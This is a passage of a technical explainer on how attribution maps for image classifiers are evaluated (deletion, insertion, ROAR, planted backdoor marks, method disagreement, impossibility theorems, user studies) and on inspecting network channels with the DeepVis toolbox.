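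But the result depends on the replacement value. If we replace *x*<sub>1</sub> with 1 instead of 0 but still replace *x*<sub>2</sub> with 0, deleting *x*<sub>1</sub> first gives 1.5, 1.5 and 1, while deleting *x*<sub>2</sub> first gives 1.5, 1 and 1, so the gradient's ranking now scores better. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that deletion and insertion rankings of attribution methods are also highly sensitive to this choice in practice, so it is better to run the test with at least two replacements, such as the average colour and a blurred copy of the photograph.

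Deletion and insertion can also rank explanations differently. Suppose a score equals the larger of two ear activations plus half a whisker activation, and all three activations are 1, so the score is 1.5. Deleting the left ear changes nothing because the right ear's activation is still 1, while deleting the whiskers lowers the score to 1. An explanation that picks the whiskers therefore does better on deletion. If we start from nothing, the left ear alone gives 1 and the whiskers alone give 0.5, so an explanation that picks the ear does better on insertion. Neither result is wrong, because deletion measures whether a feature is necessary and insertion measures whether it is sufficient. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) examines reversals of this kind between published measures of faithfulness.

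Deleting inputs in random order is a useful control. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) deleted inputs to a forecasting model both in order of attribution and in random order. Across 30 data series, deleting in order of attribution changed the forecasts much faster. For photographs, the randomly deleted areas should have the same texture as the map, because blanking a compact block produces a very different image from blanking scattered dots.

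Deletion tests and randomisation tests can give opposite results. Binder and colleagues took 1000 ImageNet photographs and replaced the 30 patches that each map ranked highest with patches from a blurred copy. Guided backpropagation, which fails the randomisation test, did substantially better than the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. Several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation also beat those three. Guided backpropagation's sharp pictures can still locate areas that affect the score, perhaps because the network's strongest activations are there. The method is therefore useful for finding such areas, but not for explaining why the network chose one class over another.

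### Retraining after removal

Sundararajan and colleagues objected that a score may fall in a deletion test only because the altered image is unlike those the network was trained on. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. When they blanked a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs, the accuracy of a network trained on intact photographs fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on photographs with 90% of the pixels blanked reached 63.53%, so the remaining pixels still held most of the information, but the original network couldn't use it.

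Their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), builds on this result. For each attribution method, they ranked the pixels of every training and test image, replaced the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour, and trained a new network from scratch on the altered images. If the method had found the informative pixels, the new network should do badly. For comparison, they also removed pixels at random and in the order given by an edge detector.

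The gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than random removal on three sets of photographs, and no better than the edge detector. Ordinary SmoothGrad didn't help, but two variants did far better than random removal. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the gradients from the noisy copies before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance.

Part of the poor result seems to come from how Hooker and colleagues ranked the pixels. They used signed values, so a pixel with a strongly negative gradient counted as one of the least important. When they squared the values first, the same three methods did slightly better than random. The rest of the improvement in SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad must come from combining many noisy copies, and Hooker and colleagues could not explain it. They noticed that these two methods tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed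 pixels scattered across the image.

*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) suggests one reason, finding that ROAR has a persistent bias related to how blurry a map is. Neighbouring pixels contain much the same information, so a new network can often fill in scattered gaps but not the large holes that a blurry map makes. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) gives direct evidence of this bias. Smoothing the maps from its method raised their ROAR performance to that of Grad-CAM, although smoothing adds no information about the network.

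ROAR has a more basic limitation, which Hooker and colleagues acknowledge: it evaluates a retrained network, not the one the map explains. Their own demonstration shows how the two can differ. They generated data with 16 features, only four of which were informative about the label, and deliberately ranked the 12 uninformative ones first. When they removed features in that order without retraining, a linear model's accuracy soon fell, but with retraining it held until they began removing the informative features. Hooker and colleagues took this as proof that retraining is necessary.

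However, all 16 features shared a common source of noise. A model can use an uninformative feature to cancel noise in an informative one. For example, if *x*<sub>1</sub> is signal plus noise and *x*<sub>2</sub> is the noise alone, the model can compute *x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub>. This model relies on *x*<sub>2</sub>, and deleting *x*<sub>2</sub> without retraining correctly shows this. In the 16-feature data, a retrained model can cancel the noise with whichever features remain. ROAR therefore tests whether the removed features held information that the remaining ones lack, not whether the original model used them.

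ROAR requires too much computation for most users. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks on each of 540 altered data sets, for a total of 2,700 training runs. The 540 include data sets for a variant that keeps the top-ranked pixels and removes the rest. Later studies have mostly used much smaller data sets such as CIFAR-10.

### Planting a known answer

Another test uses a task where the relevant part of the input is known in advance. Yona and Greenfeld added random shapes to pictures of digits and trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. Both networks reached 99% accuracy, so a correct map of the same picture should mark the shape for the first network and the digit for the second. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation both did this.

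Another test used pairs of small ImageNet photographs joined together. One photograph in each pair showed an object from a list that included espresso and banana, and the other showed an object from a list that included baboon and payphone. The network had to name the object from the first list, whichever half it was in. For a picture of an espresso and a baboon, both methods marked only the espresso, while the maps from a random network marked both halves.

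Even here the correct map is not completely certain, because the designer knows which part of the image determines the label but not how the network uses the image. The network could use the baboon to work out which half to ignore, in which case a faithful map should mark the baboon too. The network for paired photographs was also only about 77% accurate, so it had not fully learned the intended rule. It is safer to change the planted object after training and check that the network's output changes with it.

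A backdoor gives testers more control. They train a network to give a chosen answer whenever a small mark appears in the image, confirm that adding the mark changes the answer, and then check whether the map highlights it. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark* uses this idea. A small mark that decides the answer alone is easier to find than the many overlapping cues in an ordinary photograph. Passing the test is therefore good evidence that a method can find a single strong cue, but weaker evidence that it can find cues such as fur, ears and background when they act together.

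### Which rankings agree

Sarpong and Commey observe that different evaluations on the same benchmarks have reached incompatible conclusions about which method is most faithful. Results agree more within a single kind of test. In ROAR experiments on CIFAR-10, *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) and *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation* both rank Grad-CAM among the best methods and integrated gradients among the weak ones. In the second study, removing up to 70% of the pixels, as chosen by integrated gradients or guided backpropagation, didn't lower the retrained network's accuracy. This fits Hooker and colleagues' results on larger photographs. But Grad-CAM's maps are very smooth, so ROAR's bias may explain some of Grad-CAM's lead.

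Recent benchmarks mostly use deletion and insertion, often on models that answer questions about images. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) compared eight methods on such a model, using the usual insertion and deletion scores and the MAS versions of both, which also take the size of the attributions into account. On questions that the model answered correctly, the paper's own method, VTRACE, came first on all four measures, and ReAGent and HETA always took the last two places. The middle of the ranking was less stable. AttnLRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation for attention, came second on ordinary insertion but fifth on MAS insertion. Large differences between methods therefore seem more reliable than small ones, at least among closely related measures.

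A method can also score highly because of how it is designed. *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) works with methods that search for the best order of regions. The basic search adds whichever region raises the model's score most and repeats until none are left, which takes 2,080 forward passes for 64 regions. This search directly maximises what an insertion test measures, so its lead over gradient methods on that test is unsurprising.

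The repair experiment is more informative. When a model wrongly detected an object in a picture, masking a small set of regions found by the search corrected the error in 94.44% of cases for one model and 96.00% for another. Those regions clearly affected the model's output, although the search had also used the model's outputs to choose them.

*Learn to Rank* (2026) acknowledges that training its system to produce good rankings creates a similar problem. It therefore also reports results on MAS, on ROAD (a removal test that avoids retraining) and on how well the maps match the outlines of objects, and says its advantage holds on all three. These tests help, but they are not fully independent. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* finds the blurriness bias in ROAD too, and matching an object's outline shows plausibility more than faithfulness.

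Each test would justify a different claim about the "Egyptian cat" map in DeepVis. If the map changes when fc8's weights are randomised, it depends on the learned weights, but a map that looks like pure noise could depend on them too. If, for several replacement colours, blanking the cat's face lowers the score more than blanking other areas of the same size and shape, the face affects the score, though the test can't show how much each pixel contributes. If the method finds a planted mark in a retrained copy of the network, it can detect that kind of cue. A good ROAR result would show that the highlighted pixels in such photographs carry information that the remaining pixels lack, whether or not this network uses it.

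## What an attribution map can and cannot support

A map that passes the randomisation and deletion tests depends on what the network has learned and marks places that affect the output. People usually want to conclude more from it, such as whether the "Egyptian cat" score would rise if the cat's face were brighter, whether the network relies on something it should ignore, or what distinguishes Egyptian cats from other cats in reality. The map may not contain the answer to any of these questions. Methods that pass the same tests can also give different maps for the same prediction.

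### Why methods disagree

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists who use attribution methods at work. Twenty-two said they almost always apply several methods to the same prediction, and 21 said they had often seen the methods disagree. They mostly meant that the methods picked different top features, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs. One participant had seen a past bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another. Participants mostly didn't count a difference in the numbers as disagreement, since 24 of them thought that values from different methods were not comparable.

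Krishna and colleagues turned these complaints into six measures. Feature agreement is the share of the top *k* features that two explanations have in common. Rank agreement counts only the shared features that have the same position in both lists, sign agreement counts only those with the same sign, and signed rank agreement requires both. If one explanation's top three features are age, earlier offences and sex, and another's are earlier offences, age and race, their feature agreement is 2/3 but their rank agreement is 0. The last two measures compare how the explanations order a chosen set of features, one by rank correlation and the other by the share of feature pairs that both put in the same order.

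The study compared the gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad with two methods that need no gradients, LIME and KernelSHAP. LIME runs the model on many altered copies of the input, fits a linear model to the outputs and uses the linear model's weights as attributions. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values.

One of the four data sets came from COMPAS, a commercial program that rates how likely defendants are to reoffend. Krishna and colleagues trained a network to reproduce its ratings from seven features. For 10 of the 15 pairs of attribution methods, the rank correlation was negative for several defendants. In a network that sorts news sentences by topic, most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1 among the top 11 words. For photographs, the rank correlation between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001 across pixels. LIME and KernelSHAP, which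 rated whole regions of the same photographs, had a correlation of 0.90. Krishna and colleagues suggest that disagreement depends on the size of the parts being rated, but this comparison can't show that because the methods differ too.

The COMPAS results show that much of the conflict between methods arises because they measure different things. The gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. The first pair measures sensitivity, while the second measures contribution. These can give different but correct rankings of features, even in a linear model. If a score is 5*a* + *b*, with *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 3, the gradient is (5, 1), which ranks *a* first, while the contributions from a baseline of zero are (0.5, 3), which ranks *b* first.

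The choice of baseline can also reverse the order of importance, as it did for the two-input function used to explain integrated gradients. Two people who apply integrated gradients to the same model and input could therefore disagree about which feature is most important if they choose different baselines.

Sarpong and Commey propose a short procedure for investigating such conflicts. The investigator first checks that both methods explain the same output and divide the input into the same features, then compares their baselines and how each method makes a feature "absent". Rerunning each method with more steps or samples then shows how much of the difference is approximation error. Only a difference that remains after these checks is a real disagreement.

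Few practitioners seem to work this way. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and engineers pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network. For each pair of methods, they used the defendant for whom the two explanations correlated best, yet participants answered 68% of the time that the explanations mostly or completely disagreed. When participants had to choose, they picked KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time and gradient times input 7.0%. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or how recent it was, and another third were that the explanation matched their intuition, which is a judgement of plausibility. Of the fourteen participants who reported seeing disagreements in their own work, seven had a personal rule for choosing, five had no way to resolve them, and only two would measure faithfulness.

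Another response is to train networks so that explanation methods disagree less. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) adds agreement between methods to the training objective, which lets developers control the level of disagreement. This may make explanations less confusing, but agreement is weak evidence of faithfulness. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows formally that methods satisfying the usual axioms tend to produce similar attributions. Two such methods may agree because they share a definition of importance, even if that definition doesn't fit the user's question.

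### What the impossibility theorem shows

Even someone who has settled on one method and one baseline can read too much into the result. Suppose a model has a single input, the baseline is 0 and the current input is 1. Consider three possible models:

- *f*(*x*) = *x*
- *g*(*x*) = 3*x* up to 0.5, and 2 − *x* beyond
- *h*(*x*) = 1 − *x* up to 0.5, and *x* beyond

For *g*, the slope is 3 on the first half of the path and −1 on the second, so integrated gradients gives 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. The results for all three are:

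| | *f* | *g* | *h* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients at 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Output at 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Output at 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Gradient at 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

The models *f* and *g* have the same attribution, but raising *x* raises *f* and lowers *g*. The models *f* and *h* behave identically near 1 but have different attributions, and *x* affects *h* even though the attribution for *h* is 0. Integrated gradients correctly gives the difference between the output at 1 and the output at 0, but this difference doesn't determine how the output changes when *x* moves a little from 1.

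Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this result in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Their theorem applies to every attribution method that is complete and linear. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients has both properties, as does SHAP, the family of Shapley methods that includes KernelSHAP.

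The theorem concerns how the output depends on one feature in a neighbourhood of its current value. It has two conditions:

- The feature can take a continuous range of values that extends beyond the neighbourhood, and at least some of the baseline's values lie in that outer part of the range.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine the behaviour in question inside the neighbourhood with simple piecewise linear functions outside it. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this condition for piecewise linear behaviour.

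Now suppose that a user wants to decide between two behaviours in the neighbourhood, such as "raising the feature raises the output" and "raising the feature lowers the output", and applies some rule to the attribution. Let *p* be the lowest probability of a right answer among all models with the first behaviour, and *q* the lowest among all models with the second. The theorem states that

*p* + *q* ≤ 1.

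Tossing a coin gives *p* = *q* = 0.5, and always giving the first answer gives *p* = 1 and *q* = 0. No rule that uses only the attribution can guarantee more than these two strategies, which ignore the model.

In the proof for a single feature, completeness makes the attribution equal to the model's output at the input minus its output at the baseline. The model's behaviour near the input determines the first output but not the second, so we can produce any attribution by choosing the output at the baseline. We can therefore build two models that behave differently near the input but have the same attribution, and any rule that uses only the attribution must treat them alike. Linearity extends the argument to many features, because we can use models that depend on only one of them.

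Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for small enough changes to a feature, the plain gradient can perfectly distinguish models that respond noticeably from models that barely respond, while complete and linear methods still cannot do better than guessing. But the gradient fails for larger changes, as it did with the saturated input in earlier examples.

The theorem is about guarantees for every model in a class, so attributions may still work well for most trained networks. It also does not prove that different methods must disagree, although Sarpong and Commey draw that conclusion from it. Its practical importance depends on how often attributions mislead in less contrived cases.

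Bilodeau and colleagues first examine very simple models. One example is *ax*² − *x*, where *a* is drawn from a standard normal distribution and the baseline inputs have a mean of 0 and a mean square of 0.6. At *x* = 1, any complete method gives an attribution of 0.4*a* − 1, while the slope is 2*a* − 1. The signs differ when *a* is between 0.5 and 2.5, which happens about 30% of the time.

They also trained ten networks on each of eight data sets, five of tables and three of small images. For each network, they took 20 test examples and moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. They tested whether the attributions predicted which direction would raise the output, and whether the feature had an unusually large effect. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to guessing in almost every experiment. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better than guessing on the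 tables, but no method did on the images.

The image result is good evidence against drawing conclusions from single pixels. It is weaker evidence about regions, because Bilodeau and colleagues treated each pixel as a separate feature and sampled ten pixels per test. Changing one pixel in a photograph rarely matters, and people usually look at a bright area of a map as a whole.

Studies have nevertheless drawn the kind of inference that the theorem rules out. Bilodeau and colleagues cite research that used Shapley values to judge which eligibility criteria affected the results of cancer trials. The researchers concluded that criteria with values close to zero had no effect on the hazard ratio, which compares survival between groups of patients. This doesn't follow, because an input can affect the output and still have an attribution of zero, as the input to the function *h* does.

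### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model on inputs chosen to answer it. To find out whether raising *x* from 1 to 1.1 raises *g*, we can compute both outputs without using attribution. They are 1 and 0.9, so *g* falls.

Broader questions take more runs. Suppose that we want to know whether any change to a feature of up to δ changes the output by at least ε, and that the output never changes faster than *L* times the feature. Bilodeau and colleagues describe a test that tries *n* random values of the feature and looks for a large enough change in the output. It never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real effect with probability

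1 − (1 − 2ε/(*L*δ))<sup>*n*</sup>.

If 2ε/(*L*δ) is 0.1, then 22 runs detect the effect about 90% of the time.

The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. One example tests whether a ten-pixel watermark affects the output. It takes roughly 20,000 runs to detect, with over 90% probability, an output change of more than 1% when the pixels change by 5%. Trying every possible change to all 154,587 input values of the DeepVis network is not feasible.

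A narrow question still takes little compute to answer, however. Two forward passes show whether the "Egyptian cat" score falls when a particular grey patch covers the cat's face. Nobody can try every patch, so an attribution map can help to choose one. The map provides a hypothesis, and the forward passes test it. The result applies only to that patch and that replacement colour.

### From the network to the world

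People in medicine and science often want to use a map to learn about a disease or a natural process. This takes more than the map, because a network can rely on a feature unrelated to what it predicts. For example, the model from the discussion of ROAR subtracts the noise *x*<sub>2</sub> from the noisy signal *x*<sub>1</sub>. If the signal indicates a disease, integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives *x*<sub>2</sub> an attribution of −*x*<sub>2</sub>, although *x*<sub>2</sub> is unrelated to the disease.

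Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists many popular methods that give importance to suppressors, including the gradient, integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation, LIME and SHAP. The paper treats this as a fault of the methods, but the attribution describes the model correctly, because the model does use *x*<sub>2</sub>. It would be wrong to conclude that *x*<sub>2</sub> is a symptom, or that a treatment which changes *x*<sub>2</sub> would help.

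A map can also depend on chance differences in training. *Signal or noise?* examined networks that classify electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity). The networks had the same data and task and differed only in their random seed. All performed well, but the average correlation between their attribution maps was only 0.52. It was 0.57 for the simple task of recognising a normal heart rhythm, where few parts of the recording should matter.

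Different maps need not violate implementation invariance, the axiom the paper mentions here, because networks with similar accuracy can still give different outputs for individual inputs. Each map may faithfully describe its own network, but the low correlation means that a map from one network is poor evidence about which parts of a recording are medically important. Comparing maps from several retrained networks would show which parts the maps have in common.

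*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that some of this instability is unavoidable when features are strongly correlated. If two blood tests contain nearly the same information, one accurate model may rely mostly on the first test and another equally accurate model mostly on the second. Ranking the same test first for both models would be wrong about one of them, so a ranking that is faithful to both must change between them. A stable ranking can avoid this error only by putting neither test first.

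Even a stable map shows only where something important is. *Signal or noise?* gives the example of a map that highlights the T-wave, a bump in the recording that follows each heartbeat's main spike. The network could be using the bump's height, its shape or the time interval that ends with it. The map can't show which, though a cardiologist would interpret them very differently.

### What people learn from maps

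Experiments with people show when knowing the location is enough. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested whether attribution maps help people predict a classifier's answers. The study recruited 1,150 online participants, who trained on images shown with the classifier's answers and, in most groups, attribution maps. They then predicted its answers for new images without maps. Hiding the maps at this stage matters because a map could otherwise reveal the answer without teaching participants anything about the classifier.

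In the first of three tasks, a classifier distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass, and participants could discover this bias. In the second, a classifier distinguished types of leaves that are hard for non-experts to tell apart. The third used ImageNet photographs, half of which the classifier had misclassified.

Each task had about 30 participants per group. One group saw no maps during training, and a control group saw maps of visually striking areas that had nothing to do with the classifier. Colin and colleagues divided each group's average accuracy by that of the group without maps, so a score above 1 means that the maps helped:

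| Maps shown in training | Husky or wolf | Leaves | ImageNet errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control maps | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

Every method helped on the first two tasks. In the last of three sessions on huskies and wolves, participants who had seen Grad-CAM maps predicted 84.1% of the classifier's answers, compared with 62.9% for those who had seen no maps. But no method helped with the ImageNet errors, and Grad-CAM had the lowest score on that task. The groups were too small for minor differences between methods to be reliable, but the contrast between tasks is clear.

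Attribution maps may have helped people understand the husky classifier because its rule concerned a place in the image. Once a map draws attention to the snow, the viewer can work out the rule. When a classifier mistakes one object for another, the map may mark the right object without showing which of its properties caused the mistake. Colin and colleagues report evidence for this view. None of the faithfulness measures they examined predicted whether a method would be useful to people. The difficulty of identifying what the classifier was using in a marked area was a better predictor of where maps would fail to help.

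In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied the harder problem of finding a misleading cue that nobody has warned the user about. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background to some training images of one class, so that the network would learn to rely on that cue.

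Before computing any maps, the researchers also checked whether each network relied on the cue. A network counted as relying on it if adding the cue to images of other classes changed the answer to the cue's class more than 85% of the time. For a normal network, this had to happen less than 10% of the time.

The maps were made with the gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. On images that contained a visible cue, such as the hospital tag, they could confirm that the network relied on it. They were less effective for the blurred background. They also gave false positives, marking cues that the network did not rely on. On images without the cue, maps from networks that relied on it did not differ clearly enough from those of normal networks to reveal the problem. This is expected for the hospital tag, since an X-ray without a tag has no tag for the map to mark.

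In a further experiment, 200 people rated how willing they would be to recommend a dog breed classifier. Some saw SmoothGrad maps, some other explanations, and some only the classifier's answers. Adebayo and colleagues warned half of the groups about possible misleading cues. Without this warning, participants could not detect the classifier's reliance on such cues with any of the explanations. Even with the warning, SmoothGrad did not help. Only one method did, and only for visible cues. It measures how much a network depends on a concept chosen by the user.

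*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) partly disagrees, arguing that some explanations may be able to reveal unknown cues. It proposes a score for comparing how well different kinds of explanation do this. However, a difference that a score can detect may be too subtle for a person to notice in a map.

In the husky experiment, participants learned to predict a biased classifier with the help of maps. This seems to contradict Adebayo and colleagues, but the conditions were more favourable. The snow was visible in the photographs, and during training participants repeatedly saw the maps beside the classifier's answers. In the image comparison by Adebayo and colleagues, the cue was missing from the images. The doctor and nurse classifier in the Grad-CAM paper is another favourable case, because faces and hairstyles were visible in the images and the researchers could check the training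 data for the imbalance.

Adebayo and colleagues therefore advise users who suspect a visible cue to compute the map for an image that contains it, using the class that the cue would favour. Adding and removing the cue is also worthwhile because of the false alarms. If the network's answer changes with the tag while the rest of the X-ray stays the same, the network is sensitive to the tag, whatever the map looks like.

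### What to report with a map

A reader can assess a map only if its author states how it came about. Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist of ten items, which they describe as a proposal rather than an agreed standard. They illustrate it with integrated gradients on an image classifier:

| What to state | Their example |
|---|---|
| Model, input and output | ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet; score of the predicted class before softmax |
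| Features and display of the map | Individual pixels |
| Baseline | The image after a Gaussian blur with σ = 30 pixels |
| What makes a feature "absent" | It takes its value from the baseline image |
| Path or sampling | Straight line with 200 steps |
| Axioms satisfied | Completeness, sensitivity, implementation invariance, linearity, symmetry and dummy |
| Approximation error and randomness | Error below 1% compared with 2000 steps |
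| Randomisation tests | Passes when the layers are random |
| Faithfulness and stability | Insertion score of 0.74; maximum sensitivity of 0.18 for a radius of 0.02 |
| Known weaknesses that apply | Saturation; unrealistic images along the path |

Maximum sensitivity is the largest change in the map when the input moves by no more than the stated radius. The second row of the example is too brief for the checklist, which also requires stating whether the map shows signed or absolute values and whether its author smoothed, clipped or rescaled them. These choices can change a map's appearance as much as using a different method would.

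Sarpong and Commey also warn that a map can change greatly while the prediction stays almost the same, so the prediction alone can't confirm that a map is genuine.

The checklist makes a map reproducible, but it has no separate item for the conclusion the author draws from the map. The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues is a good reason to add one, where the author states the conclusion as a prediction that rerunning the network could refute. For example, "A grey patch over the face lowers the 'Egyptian cat' score more than the same patch anywhere on the background" is specific enough to test, whereas "The network looks at the cat's face" is too vague. The author can report the scores next to the map.

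## Inspecting a network's nodes with DeepVis

Suppose we cover different parts of the cat picture and find that a patch over the face lowers the "Egyptian cat" score most. We then know that the face matters, but not what the network computes from it. To investigate that, we have to look at the nodes that are active on the face, which DeepVis was built to let us do.

In 2014, Yosinski and Lipson's live demonstration *Playing with Convnets* let conference visitors stand in front of a camera connected to a trained network and watch the activations they caused. The DeepVis toolbox, released the next year, adds several kinds of images that help a user guess what a node responds to.

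### From a picture to one channel

A session starts with an image file or a webcam stream. DeepVis runs the image forward through the network, and the user chooses a layer to display. For conv5, DeepVis shows a 16 by 16 grid of small grey images, one for each of the 256 channels. Each has 13 by 13 points, whose positions correspond to positions in the input image. A channel's place in the grid has no meaning, because the program fills the rows in numerical order.

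Even conv1, the layer with the most activations, needs only 550 by 550 points. The user can also display the pooling and normalisation layers, and the fully connected layers fc6 and fc7. The positions of the bright dots in fc6 and fc7 do not correspond to places in the photograph, but the user can still see whether the pattern changes.

Yosinski and colleagues point out that none of their network's processing is hidden from view, because the network has a single path from input to output and all the information behind a classification must pass through every layer. In a residual network, some connections bypass layers, so not every layer carries all of that information.

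Displaying all the numbers does not explain them, so the user finds and selects a channel that is bright where the picture contains something of interest. Channel 151, for example, is bright on the cat's face.

### What each pane adds

Selecting a channel updates the other panes:

| Pane | What it shows | Computed |
|---|---|---|
| Selected channel | The channel's activations, enlarged | Live |
| Backward signal | Pixels of the current picture that influence the channel | Live |
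| Top nine images | Training images that activate the channel most | In advance |
| Their deconvolutions | Parts of those nine images linked to the activation | In advance |
| Synthesised images | Nine images optimised to activate the channel | In advance |

According to the toolbox's documentation, reproduced in the software catalogue entry Ecosyste.ms' *DeepVis Toolbox*, forward and backward passes are fast enough to run live and work for any network that runs in Caffe. The other pictures take far too long to compute live, so separate programs compute them beforehand and DeepVis loads the image files. The download includes these files for the standard network, but users who bring their own network have to generate them.

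The enlarged channel shows where the response is. For channel 151 and the cat picture, it is on the cat's face.

The backward pane shows which pixels influence the channel's response. The user can choose the ordinary gradient or deconvolution, which uses a different rule at each ReLU. Deconvolution tends to reproduce parts of the photograph, so a clear image of a cat in its output is weak evidence that the channel detects cats.

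The pane stays plain grey, whichever channel is selected, if Caffe isn't computing gradients for the input image. Caffe skips them by default because training doesn't need them. To turn them on, the user has to add the line "force_backward: true" to the file that describes the network.

According to its documentation, DeepVis can also compute the derivative of any node with respect to any other, which makes it possible to connect a channel to a class. For example, a backward pass from the "Egyptian cat" score gives the derivative of that score with respect to each node in channel 151. Positive derivatives would mean that a slightly stronger response in the channel would raise the score. This is better evidence of the channel's influence than its activity alone, although saturation can still hide an effect. Yosinski and colleagues do not report this measurement, so their paper does not show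 whether channel 151 helped the network name the cat.

To find the top nine images for each channel, a program runs all 1.3 million training images through the network. For each channel, it can keep a list of the nine strongest images so far and replace the weakest whenever a new image activates the channel more strongly. It then doesn't have to store every activation, which for conv5 alone would mean about 56 billion numbers. The search for all the nodes together took 40 hours on the developers' system, or about nine images per second.

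All nine images for channel 151 show human faces, but photographs of people also share hair, collars and shoulders. The deconvolutions of the nine images help narrow down what the channel responds to, because they mark the part of each photograph linked to the activation. They have the same weakness as the live deconvolution, and they add no new photographs.

The last pane contains preferred-input images, which a program synthesises by changing pixels step by step to raise the channel's activation. Yosinski and colleagues call this approach "network-centric" because it needs only the trained network, while "dataset-centric" approaches such as the top nine images also need photographs. Synthesised images can therefore show patterns that the top nine lack. The program starts each one from a different random image, so the differences between the results give some idea of how much an image can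 vary and still activate the channel.

### Testing a guess in front of the camera

From the top nine images, a user would probably guess that channel 151 detects human faces. The user can easily test this with the webcam. If the guess is right, the channel should stay active when a person steps back, turns their head or moves into shadow, and its activations should fall when the face disappears.

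The channel stayed active when Yosinski and colleagues tried such changes. It also responded to the cat and to a photograph of lions, so they describe it as responding to human and animal faces. The top nine images alone would have suggested that it responded only to human faces.

Shrinking, turning or darkening a face tests a guess about what a channel detects better than moving the face across the screen. All the nodes in a channel apply the same filter, so a pattern that activates the channel on the left of the picture will generally activate it on the right too. A bright spot that follows the face therefore shows only that the channel responds to something that moves with the face. The network's design doesn't guarantee the same response after the other changes.

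Covering and combining objects can separate things that usually appear together. A person at a webcam shows the network both a face and shoulders, and Yosinski and colleagues found shoulder detectors in conv5 too. To find out which of the two activates channel 151, a user could cover the face with a sheet of paper and then show the camera a printed face without a body.

Objects that resemble a face in only one respect, such as a round clock or a hand, are also worth trying. A strong response to the clock would count against the guess that the channel detects faces, whereas showing the camera more faces can't reveal what else activates the channel.

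A live session leaves no record of what the user tried, which makes it easy to remember the successes and forget the rest. Saving the pictures and noting the channel's highest activation for each helps others check the result.

### Dog faces and flowers

Channel 2 of conv5 shows that the top nine images can miss part of what a channel responds to. These images suggest that the channel detects dog faces, but it also responds to the flowers on the blanket in the cat picture. No flowers appear in the top nine images or their deconvolutions, and the synthesised images show the response to flowers only partly. That response became obvious because the blanket happened to be in front of the camera.

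The top nine images miss so much because they are a tiny and extreme sample. Each training image gives 169 activations per channel, so the nine images are those with the highest of about 220 million values. Suppose that dog faces can raise a channel's activation to 100 and flowers can raise it to 60. If nine dog photographs exceed 60, no flower can appear in the pane, even if thousands of flower photographs reach 60.

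The weaker response can still matter to the network. Later layers multiply an activation of 60 by the same weights as an activation of 100, and 60 may be the channel's highest activation in a photograph without dogs. Looking at images that activate the channel moderately would give a better chance of finding the flowers. But one blanket is not enough to tell whether the channel responds to flowers in general or to a shape that these flowers share with dog faces.

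Researchers still use top-activating images in much the same way. *NeuronEye* (2026), which works with models that reason about images and text, shows the image patches that most strongly activate each node and masks everything else. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes methods that collect a node's top-activating images and generate captions for them. Automatic captions save a lot of work, but they have the same limitation, because a program given nine dog faces is unlikely to mention flowers even if the node also responds to them.

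### Local detectors and flickering outputs

After using the toolbox on many scenes, Yosinski and colleagues were surprised at how local the representations in some layers seemed. A representation is local if a single channel corresponds to one kind of thing, such as a wheel, and distributed if a wheel corresponds to a pattern of activity across many channels, none of which means much by itself. In conv4 and conv5, they found channels that seemed to detect text, flowers, fruit and faces.

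Like faces, text has no class of its own in the training labels. The paper cites a similar finding by Zhou and colleagues from 2014. Networks they trained only to recognise types of scene, such as living rooms, developed detectors for objects such as chairs, books and sofas.

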